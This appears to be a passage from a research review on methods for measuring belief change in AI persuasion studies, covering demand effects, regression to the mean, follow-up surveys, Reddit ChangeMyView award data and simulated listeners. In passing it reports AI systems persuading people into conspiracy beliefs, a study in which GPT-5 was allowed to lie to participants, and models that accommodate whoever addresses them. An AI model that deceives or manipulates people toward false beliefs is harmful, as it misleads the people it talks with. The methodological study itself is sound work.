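That bias is small relative to a 17-point effect but serious for a 7-point one. The estimate may also be too low for studies of conversation. Most of the surveys showed people a short text, and many participants couldn't identify the hypothesis even after reading it. *Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019) discusses Gaurav Sood's objection that demand effects look small only because participants are inattentive. People have to pay more attention when arguing with an AI, and a second request to rate the same claim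 makes the study's purpose fairly obvious.

Participants may report a change in belief because they think the researchers want one. To estimate how much this affects results, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2017) propose in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* deliberately telling participants what result the researchers expect. In a study of AI persuasion, researchers could tell some participants that they expect belief ratings to fall and others that they expect them to rise. If ratings fell by 9 points in the first group and 5 in the second, the fall without this pressure would probably be between 5 and 9 points.

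Asking for a first rating can also reduce the measured change, since people may not want to contradict what they said a few minutes earlier. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021) ran six experiments with and without a first rating and found no significant difference in the effects. *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025) made the same comparison with 13,163 people and found that asking twice shrank the effect by an average of 20% (95% interval 12% to 29%). At that average, a true effect of 7 points would be measured as 5.6.

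The shrinkage was mostly among people who could correctly say whether their answer had changed, which suggests that a wish to be consistent caused it. But Jordan and colleagues warn that they asked this question after people had seen the experimental material, so sorting people by their replies could have created the pattern on its own. They still recommend a first rating in most studies, because it roughly halved the standard error of the estimated effect. Getting the same precision without a first rating would take about four times as many participants.

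### Loyal answers, chance highs and coarse scales

People sometimes use a factual question to show which side they are on. In *An Unclear Gap*, Roush and Sood (2026) showed people small falls in unemployment and inflation and asked whether things had got better, stayed about the same or got worse. The question mentioned either President Obama, a Democrat, or the Republican Congress. On a scale where "better" scored 100, "about the same" 50 and "worse" 0, people rated the same figures 5 to 10 points lower when the question mentioned the party they opposed.

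Some of those people may have meant what they said, because it is debatable whether a small fall in unemployment counts as an improvement. But Mummolo and Peterson cite a 2015 study by Bullock and others in which small payments halved the gap between the parties' factual beliefs, so insincere answers may account for a good part of that gap. In a persuasion study, someone might accept an argument but still give their party's answer, which would make the effect look too small. A control group can't correct for this, because nobody in it has a new belief to hide.

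*Regression to the mean* can make a belief seem to change when it hasn't. Suppose someone's view is a steady 50, but on any given day they are equally likely to mark 40 or 60. If a study admits only people who mark above 50, this person will get in on a day when they mark 60. Their next mark will be 50 on average, so their view will seem to have dropped by 10 points.

Something like this probably happened in Costello and colleagues' control group. Its average belief in 15 popular conspiracy theories rose by 1.6 points during the study, but its belief in the theories that each person had first rated above the midpoint fell by 3.3 points. Among people who had argued with the AI, belief in such theories fell by 9.4 points. Without the control group, about a third of that fall would have looked like an effect of the conversation.

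Random assignment solves this problem, because the researchers select both groups in the same way. It remains a problem for studies that report only how far people moved, and for claims about which people moved most, since someone who happened to mark 95 the first time has a lot of room to come down.

Coarse scales add a different kind of error. If the only options are "true", "unsure" and "false", a person whose credence goes from 0.40 to 0.60 may tick "unsure" both times, while another who goes from 0.64 to 0.68 may switch to "true". In Jordan and colleagues' experiments, 19% of the people who gave the same answer twice said that their view had changed. Some of them may have moved by less than one step on the scale, and others may have misremembered their first answer.

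A scale from 0 to 100 avoids most of this, but an average fall of 12 points could still mean that everyone moved by 12 or that one person in five moved by 60. It therefore helps to report how many people crossed the midpoint. In Costello and colleagues' first study, 27.4% of those who argued with the AI ended below it, compared with 2.4% of the control group. In the Science News article *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories*, the psychologist Robbie Sutton pointed out that most people still believed their theory. He also doubts that the conversations removed the needs that had drawn people to it.

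### Asking again after weeks or months

Costello and colleagues surveyed the participants in their first study again after 10 days and two months, and found no significant change in belief since the end of the conversation. If people had only wanted to please the researchers, the effect should mostly have disappeared by then. Some participants didn't reply, and they may have been the ones who had gone back to their old view. When the researchers assumed that all of them had, the effect was still 12.7 points.

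*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that much more of the change in belief faded. In this study, AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers. People rated their agreement with a policy before and after discussing it by text for about 14 minutes. In September 2026, five to ten months later, 2,782 of them rated their agreement again.

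| Persuader | Effect right after the conversation | Effect 5 to 10 months later | 95% interval for the later effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Human | 7.3 points | 0.4 points | −1.1 to 1.9 |

About a seventh of the AI's effect remained. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that inattention, or a wish to tell researchers what they want to hear, cannot easily explain this remainder. That seems right, but we can infer little from it about the other six-sevenths. Some people may have been sincerely convinced and then forgotten the reasons or heard good arguments on the other side, while others may never have changed their minds.

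It isn't clear why one effect lasted and the other mostly didn't. Hackenburg and colleagues waited longer before measuring again, and they asked about policies, on which people keep hearing opposing arguments. Participants in Costello and colleagues' study discussed their own reasons for believing that something had happened. An experiment that used both kinds of question and the same delay could separate these explanations.

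### Money and related beliefs

Researchers can also test whether a conversation makes people willing to give something up, such as money. In Hackenburg and colleagues' last experiment, some people talked with Claude Opus 4.6 and others with one of 18 canvassers from a company that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. Each person then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. On average, people who had talked with a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more than the control group, and those who had talked with the AI gave 21.3 pence more. When the researchers offered people a new £1 about four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

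People gave away real money, so the difference wasn't only in what they said. But someone could give a few pence just to look generous, and a donation isn't a direct measure of belief. A person may have thought all along that the charity saves lives and given because the AI was better at asking. In people's ratings, the AI's largest leads over the canvassers were for helping them plan a donation (15.0 points) and building up their commitment step by step (12.6). Its lead for explaining what a donation achieves was smaller (10.3). Hackenburg and colleagues also cite their earlier finding that AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be uncorrelated. A change in behaviour therefore can't confirm a change in belief unless the behaviour clearly depends on that belief.

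Paying participants for accurate answers, for instance by Brier score, is a closer check on what they believe. It should reduce answers given out of loyalty, as the payments in Bullock's study seem to have done. But it works only for questions that the researchers can mark. In persuasion studies, participants may also treat the AI's argument as a hint about which answer the researchers will mark as correct, and give that answer for the money without believing it.

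A real change of belief should also affect a person's other beliefs. In Costello and colleagues' first study, average belief in the 15 popular conspiracy theories fell by 3.1 points after a conversation about a single theory, and was still 2.5 points below its starting level two months later. Learning to give a different answer about one statement would not explain this drop. But people might have learned that the researchers disapproved of conspiracy theories in general and adjusted all their answers.

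Beliefs that follow logically from the one under discussion would give a more specific test. Someone who stops believing that an election was stolen should also lower their estimate of how many votes were forged, but has no new reason to doubt that a tobacco company hid its research. If both beliefs fell equally, the conversation would have made the person more dismissive rather than better informed. The two kinds of belief also need to be comparable in other ways. The PsyPost report *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work* describes a meta-analysis in which effects were larger when arguments directly addressed the measured belief, so a smaller effect on a more distant belief is normal.

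### When a false belief lasts

A change can pass all of these checks and still take someone further from the truth. Suppose a conversation lowers a person's credence in a claim from 0.80 to 0.63, and it stays there for years. The person's Brier score improves from 0.64 to 0.40 if the claim is false, but worsens from 0.04 to 0.14 if it is true. The measured effect is 17 percentage points in both cases. The worse outcome is a real possibility, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite experiments in which AI persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs as well as to give them up.

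Costello and colleagues' result looks like progress because nearly all the theories were unsupported and a professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 sampled claims by the AI as true. In 1.2% of cases, people named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's programme of mind-control experiments. Their belief didn't fall, a statistically significant difference from the effect on the other theories. But there were so few of these people that the 95% interval for the effect on them runs from a fall of 39 points to a rise of 52. The AI may also have argued less forcefully against theories it had good evidence for, in which case we can learn little from the result about how well people resist bad arguments.

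Where nobody knows the right answer, researchers can instead test whether people respond more to strong arguments than to weak ones. They would assign some people at random to strong arguments for a claim and others to weak arguments for the same claim, and compare the effects. Suppose they did this for two forms of debate:

| | Effect of strong arguments | Effect of weak arguments | Average | Difference |
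|---|---|---|---|---|
| First form | 12 points | 10 points | 11 points | 2 points |
| Second form | 9 points | 1 point | 5 points | 8 points |

The first form is more than twice as persuasive as the second, but its listeners hardly distinguish good arguments from bad ones, so the second is better for epistemic progress.

Psychologists have compared people's responses to strong and weak arguments for decades. In a 1981 experiment, Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman gave students strong or weak arguments for a new graduation exam. The quality of the arguments mattered more to students who thought the exam would affect them, while the others paid more attention to whether the source was an expert. A debate format could be tested by checking whether it makes listeners respond more to the quality of the arguments and less to the expertise of the source.

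It is hard to decide which arguments are strong. Psychologists have often done this by asking other people which arguments they find convincing. If the main participants then move further for those arguments, this shows that the two groups are persuaded by similar arguments, which may include the same fallacies. For evidence with a known reliability, Bayes' rule sets an exact standard. A person who gives a claim a probability of 0.5 should move 30 points for a witness who is right 80% of the time, and 10 points for one who is right 60% of the time. A person who moves 20 points in both cases is ignoring the difference. For ordinary arguments, specialists would have to judge whether the reasons support the conclusion, regardless of how persuasive they are.

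Studies that vary the conversation itself come close to this test. *Just the facts* tested eight versions of the dialogues about conspiracy theories on 1,297 people and found that the effect persisted in most of them. How to interpret this depends on what changed between the versions. If the effect survives a change of tone, that suggests people were attending to the content, but if it survived the removal of all the evidence, that would suggest they were not.

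When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and lost its whole advantage over the debaters they had coached. People also rated its arguments as weaker. It could be reasonable for people to be persuaded more when the AI makes more claims, since more evidence ought to persuade them more. But accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion, and the share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had made things up.

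These last results are correlations, because the researchers didn't assign people to true or false claims. They also don't prove that the listeners reasoned badly. Someone who can't look anything up can't tell an invented statistic from a real one, and may be right to give both the same weight. A fair test of sensitivity to argument strength needs weak arguments whose faults listeners could find for themselves, such as the claim that 91 can't be prime because it ends in 1.

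## Do automatic scores and simulated listeners predict what people come to believe?

Developers who want to compare thousands of debates can't survey people about each one, so they often use a *proxy measure*, an easily observed quantity that stands in for the one they care about. The proxy might be a language model's rating of how persuasive a reply is, or the change in belief of a *simulated listener*, a program that takes a person's place in the conversation. Either proxy has to match what happens to people's beliefs, but researchers know those beliefs only from people's reports, which a wish to please or to seem consistent can distort. A validation study therefore compares one imperfect measure with another, and if they don't match, either could be wrong.

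### Comparing two imperfect measures

*Validity* is the degree to which a measure captures what it is said to measure. A measure has *convergent validity* if it agrees with other measures of the same thing, and *discriminant validity* if it doesn't agree too closely with measures of something else.

Suppose two AI judges read 200 conversations in which people discussed a claim. Each judge gives every conversation a persuasiveness score, for how far the person probably moved, and a genuineness score, for how far good reasons caused the movement. The people rated the claim before and after. A month later, researchers tested whether they still held their new view and could explain the reasons for it. These correlations are invented:

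| Correlation of the judge's genuineness score with | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| People's results a month later | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| People's immediate change in rating | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| The judge's own persuasiveness score | 0.20 | 0.90 |

The judges look equally good on the month-later test. But Judge B's genuineness score is nearly the same as its persuasiveness score, so training debaters to raise the genuineness score would mostly make them more persuasive.

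Random errors make correlations smaller. A measure's *reliability* is the correlation between its results when someone repeats it, and two measures can't be expected to correlate more strongly than the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If the month-later test has a reliability of 0.5 and the judge's score 0.8, the highest correlation to expect is √0.4 = 0.63, so 0.50 is a good result. Shared errors make correlations larger. If a confident tone raises both the judge's scores and people's ratings, the two will correlate even if neither depends on the reasons given. Small samples make the estimate less certain. With 200 conversations, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.50 is 0.39 to 0.60, but with 20 it is 0.07 to 0.77.

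### A public award for a changed view

On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, from which He and colleagues took some of their questions, people report changes in their beliefs without being asked by researchers. In *Winning Arguments*, Tan, Niculae and colleagues (2016) compiled a dataset of more than 20,000 discussions from the forum, dating from 2013 to 2015. Posters must use at least 500 characters to explain the view they want others to challenge. When a reply changes a poster's view, they answer it with the character Δ (delta) and explain how and why their view changed. Other users can also award deltas, but Tan and colleagues counted only the original poster's.

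The award is a better criterion than an outsider's guess because the person who held the view decides whether it changed and which reply changed it. The forum had over 3 million users by March 2023, according to *Emergent Influence Networks in Good-Faith Online Discussions* (2023), but its posters are an unusual group. Its rules ask them to accept that they may be wrong, which excludes many of the people whose minds are hardest to change. The award is also public, so a poster may sometimes give one out of courtesy.

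The absence of an award is harder to interpret. Going by the awards, persuasion failed in about 70% of the cases Tan and colleagues analysed. But as *Changing Views* (2019) points out, nobody can tell which arguments persuaded someone unless that person says so. A poster who gives no award may have found the reply weak, never read it, or moved a little without mentioning it. In discussions with at least ten challengers, the first two were three times as likely to win an award as the tenth, and entering early was also an advantage among newcomers to the forum. Posters may have stopped reading or already changed their minds before the tenth challenger replied. An automatic judge that rated a strong but unread tenth reply as persuasive would be scored as wrong against the award data.

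The award also doesn't record how far the poster moved or for how long. A poster can give the same Δ for adding an exception to a view as for abandoning it. Someone would have to ask the poster again later to find out whether the change lasted. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, most of the effect of AI persuasion on policy views had faded within months. Even if the change lasts, the award shows only that a view changed, because posters can give one for a false argument.

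### Conceding a point first

Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026), in *Change My View?*, looked for what wins awards in 3,051 of these debates. Language models labelled the replies for ten strategies, and a regression estimated how each strategy related to success. Five had a statistically significant association with awards:

| Strategy | Coefficient | p |
|---|---|---|
| Conceding and compromising | +0.86 | < 0.001 |
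| Building empathy and rapport | +0.39 | < 0.001 |
| Using logical reasoning and evidence | −0.16 | 0.029 |
| Challenging assumptions and arguments | −0.37 | < 0.001 |
| Deflecting and diverting attention | −0.48 | < 0.001 |

A positive coefficient means awards were more likely. The regression let each strategy's effect vary with an AI forecast of the debate's outcome, so we can't convert the coefficients directly into odds.

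In one debate, a poster argued that a well-paid but unpleasant job is better than an enjoyable one with lower pay. An unsuccessful challenger began by saying that the poster had not considered happiness. The successful challenger first agreed that more money helps up to a point, then argued that it matters less once a person is comfortable.

*Change My View*, a philosophical paper by Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia on the same data, explains the pattern with a model in which evidence affects belief through background assumptions, such as whether the speaker is reliable. Suppose two people both give a claim a credence of 0.8 if the speaker is reliable and 0.4 if not. After hearing the speaker, one is 90% sure the speaker is reliable and the other only 30%, so their credences in the claim are 0.76 and 0.52. If a concession had left the second person 60% sure, that person's credence would be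 0.64, and the gap would halve from 0.24 to 0.12.

This is a plausible reason for conceding a point, but it also describes how a charming speaker can mislead people. If the concession raises the listener's trust without the speaker being any more reliable, the listener changes their mind for a bad reason and may still give an award. A simpler explanation is that a reply accepting half of the poster's view leaves the poster less to give up. The analysis didn't control for a reply's length, its place in the discussion or the topic. Human checking of its strategy labels was limited to a manual inspection of 200 replies.

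The negative coefficient for evidence is a weak reason to think that evidence makes replies less persuasive. Freeborn and colleagues warn that the label may include replies that merely mention evidence. Tan and colleagues found that successful replies contained more links than unsuccessful ones, and this held when the researchers cut the longer of two opening replies to the length of the shorter.

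Freeborn and colleagues also had two versions of Llama forecast, partway through a debate, whether the poster would give an award. The larger model had a Brier score of 0.312, which improved to 0.238 after they rescaled its forecasts. This was still slightly worse than a reference forecast that gives every debate the same average chance of success, which scored about 0.231 based on the reported figures. By this measure, reading the conversation did not help the model predict awards.

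### Eight models in the poster's place

Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, tested whether language models and posters find the same replies persuasive. They made 3,016 pairs by matching each reply that had directly won an award with a reply to the same post that had not. They then had eight models each play the poster, read one reply at a time, and answer whether it had changed their view.

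The best model, GPT-5.5, was right 58.9% of the time and the worst, GPT-4o-mini, 53.9%. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time. Measured by kappa, which corrects for chance, the models' agreement with posters ranged from 0.079 to 0.178, while their agreement with one another ranged from 0.190 to 0.548. Agreement between models' ratings could therefore look like convergent validity when it comes from tendencies the models share with each other but not with people.

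Some of the disagreement with posters probably comes from noise in the awards, since a reply could count as unsuccessful even if its author won the poster over in a later exchange. Chen and colleagues also didn't ask other people to judge the same replies, so we don't know how well a person would do. But noisy awards can't explain why Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite's answers indicated a changed view for about 80% of the replies, and GLM-4.7's for only about 33%.

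Changing the models' perspective had an even larger effect. When the prompt told them to predict the poster's reaction as an outside observer instead of playing the poster, all eight became less likely to predict that a reply had persuaded the poster. The share of replies that Gemini classified as persuasive fell from about 80% to 20%, while its accuracy barely changed (54.4% and 53.2%). Chen and colleagues suggest that a model playing the poster tends to accommodate whoever is addressing it. A developer using Gemini as a simulated listener could therefore conclude that the same replies persuade most people or hardly anyone, depending on the wording of the prompt.

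Chen and colleagues also compared replies by persuasion strategy, using a model's labels for appeals to reason, emotion and credibility. These are the shares of replies that succeeded:

| Strategy in the reply | With posters | With models, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion only | 41.7% | 24.3% |
| Credibility only | 30.8% | 29.7% |
| Credibility and emotion | 42.9% | 49.1% |
| Reason, credibility and emotion | 57.1% | 65.9% |

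They conclude that models give too little weight to emotion and too much to credibility. The evidence about emotion is thin, because only about 60 replies (1%) relied on emotion alone. Replies that combined emotion with credibility did better with models than with posters. The models also didn't overrate credibility when it appeared alone, though such replies were even rarer. Moving to the observer's perspective lowered success rates most for replies that appealed to reason, by 23.5 to 26 points, compared with 14 to 20 points for the others.

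The difference in how people and models respond to new material is better supported because it is based on all the replies. Replies that shared less vocabulary with the original post were more likely to persuade posters and less likely to persuade models. Training debaters to persuade such a model could therefore teach them to repeat the listener's own terms when a new point would do more to change a person's mind.

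*Ψ-Bench* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. An AI judge's score for a reply's effect matched the forum's awards well. But the judge may only have had to recognise that the listener had announced a change of mind, which is much easier than predicting one from the argument. *Ψ-Bench* omits this score for counselling conversations because that dataset lacks the patients' later reactions, which suggests that the judge normally sees how the listener responded.

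Models also do better when the task is to predict which argument people will call more persuasive. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), a model agreed with the majority of human annotators 72% of the time, while two annotators agreed with each other 56% of the time. This comparison overstates the model's advantage, because a majority is less erratic than one person. A fairer baseline is the share of annotators who were in the majority, which averaged about 65%. But people can prefer an argument without changing their beliefs, so this result doesn't show that the model can predict changes in belief.

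### Tracing beliefs turn by turn

*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) collected more detailed reports with a system called PersuasionTrace. Participants rated a claim from 0 to 100 before a conversation with GPT-5, after each of its messages, and at the end. GPT-5 argued against the side they leaned towards and was allowed to lie. Of the 255 conversations, 106 were about participants' own decisions, 84 were about the claim that social media are making people stupid, and 32 were about standard debate topics. Another 24 were held by voice, and 9 were controls.

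In those 84 conversations, 44 people hardly moved. The other 40 moved by an average of about 44 points, mostly early on, and then drifted part of the way back. A study with only a first and last rating would have missed this drift. These may not be two distinct kinds of people, however, because the researchers set their algorithm to find two groups and acknowledge that the groups mainly reflect how far people moved overall.

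Moore and colleagues then built a simulated listener around a *Bayesian network*, a set of linked claims in which the probability of one depends on others. For example, the belief that short videos reduce attention span might support the claim about social media. When a message arrives, a language model splits it into separate points and rates how strongly each one bears on each belief. As in Yang and colleagues' Belief Engine, a program then multiplies the odds of the belief for a supporting point and divides them for an opposing one, in this case by

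1 + *f* × *u*,

where *f* combines the point's relevance with its rhetorical force, and *u* is how clearly it supports or opposes the belief. Finally, a language model writes a reply that fits the updated beliefs.

Suppose the listener gives the belief about attention span a probability of 0.40, and a supporting point has *f* = 0.6 and *u* = 0.8. The odds of the belief rise from 0.67 to 0.99, so its probability rises to about 0.50. If the claim about social media has a probability of 0.7 when the belief is true and 0.3 when it is false, the claim's probability rises from 0.46 to 0.50.

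Moore and colleagues compared this listener with a plain language model and with a language model that had the network described in its prompt:

| Listener | Human-likeness (0 to 100) | Replay error | Extra movement when the persuader only repeats itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 81.3 | 0.1429 | −0.069 |
| Language model with network in prompt | 64.2 | 0.1450 | +0.098 |
| Plain language model | 64.7 | 0.1454 | +0.076 |
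| People | 80.0 | 0.1507 | Not tested |

The Bayesian listener's best result is for human-likeness, but GPT-5.4 rather than people assigned those scores, after reading each conversation and the ratings made along the way. The result therefore shows that the Bayesian listener behaves in ways that one model rates as human-like. Moore and colleagues also report using 50 human conversations for this comparison, but they list only 32 in the group that supplied them.

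The replay error compares the simulated listeners with people. Each listener started with the beliefs of one of the 84 participants and went through a new conversation. The error, on a scale from 0 to 1, averages how far the listeners differed from the human results in their final belief about the claim, their final related beliefs, and how much the related beliefs changed. The Bayesian listener's error was only 0.0025 lower than the plain model's, and Moore and colleagues treat this as a pilot result. The test uses beliefs only from the start and end of a conversation, so it doesn't show whether the listener's beliefs rise and fall as people's do in between.

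All the simulated listeners had smaller errors than the comparison between people, which uses one person's answer to predict another's. A simulator can achieve this by giving typical answers and never reproducing how much people vary, so a smaller error doesn't show that it responds as people do. For example, if three similar people end at 40, 50 and 60, predicting one person's answer from another's is off by 13 points on average, while always predicting 50 is off by 7.

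The last column shows how much more the listeners' beliefs moved when a persuader only repeated that the claim was true or false than when GPT-5 argued with them. The plain model's beliefs moved more in response to repetition, which is a good reason to distrust it. But the measure ignores the direction of movement. In one case, the persuader repeated that a claim about governments' right to censor the internet was false, and the model's belief in the claim rose from 0.03 to 0.92. The model may have been reporting agreement with the persuader instead of with the claim. Moore and colleagues didn't test bare repetition on people and had to assume that it wouldn't work.

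The choice of listener can change which debater looks best. Moore and colleagues ranked five AI persuaders and the repeating program by how far they moved each listener. The repeating program came second of six with the plain model, first with the model that had the network in its prompt, and last with the Bayesian network. They didn't test the same persuaders on people to see which ranking was right.

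*DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) has much more human data for such comparisons. In groups of four, 2,788 people held discussions across 107 topics, and everyone privately rated their opinion on a six-point scale before and after. Unlike the forum's awards, these ratings include people who were not persuaded. Language models playing the participants reached agreement more readily than the real groups did. Training on the human conversations reduced this difference, but the models' changes of opinion still didn't fully match people's.

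Even a simulated listener that imitated people perfectly would measure persuasion rather than epistemic progress, because it would report believing GPT-5's lies as often as people do. It would be useful for predicting harm, but a developer who rewarded debaters for changing its reported beliefs would also reward successful lies.

### Checks against people and checks against models

Researchers have checked many of the scores in this field against some data from people, but often on a narrower question than the one they use the scores to answer.

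| Measure | Comparison with people | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| Credences behind He and colleagues' Martingale Score | Two people, on 20 and 18 problems | Whether people give similar credences, not similar changes |
| Jang and colleagues' discourse quality scores | Two researchers coding a sample | Whether coders read a text alike (poor for justification) |
| Wang and Yang's reasoning alignment | Three medically trained raters, 50 pairs of responses | Whether reasoning looks similar (correlation of 0.26) |
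| Chen and colleagues' model verdicts | Forum awards for 3,016 pairs of replies | Whether a poster announced a change (slight agreement) |
| Moore and colleagues' Bayesian listener | 84 conversations about one claim | Beliefs after a conversation (no clear lead over a plain model) |
| Moore and colleagues' human-likeness score | None, only GPT-5.4's ratings | Whether a conversation looks human to a model |
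| Yao and colleagues' sycophancy score | None reported | |
| Wan and colleagues' ratings of misleading summaries | None, only GPT-5's judgement | Whether a model thinks lost facts would mislead a reader |

Researchers have also compared simulated groups with real ones in a few cases, including the Korean reactor panel, whose majority the agents failed to reproduce. Other simulations don't attempt this. For example, *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) tracks how influence spreads among AI agents and does not focus on how closely they resemble people. That is reasonable for studying the agents, but the results can't replace a study of human belief.

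Only the comparisons by Chen and Moore test a score against people's reported changes in belief, and neither gives much support for replacing people with models. Tests of discriminant validity are even harder to find. A developer could run one by giving an AI judge the conversations from existing studies that questioned people again after weeks or months, and asking it to predict who would keep their new view. If the judge's genuineness score predicted this no better than the size of each person's immediate change did, the score would add nothing to an ordinary measure of persuasion.
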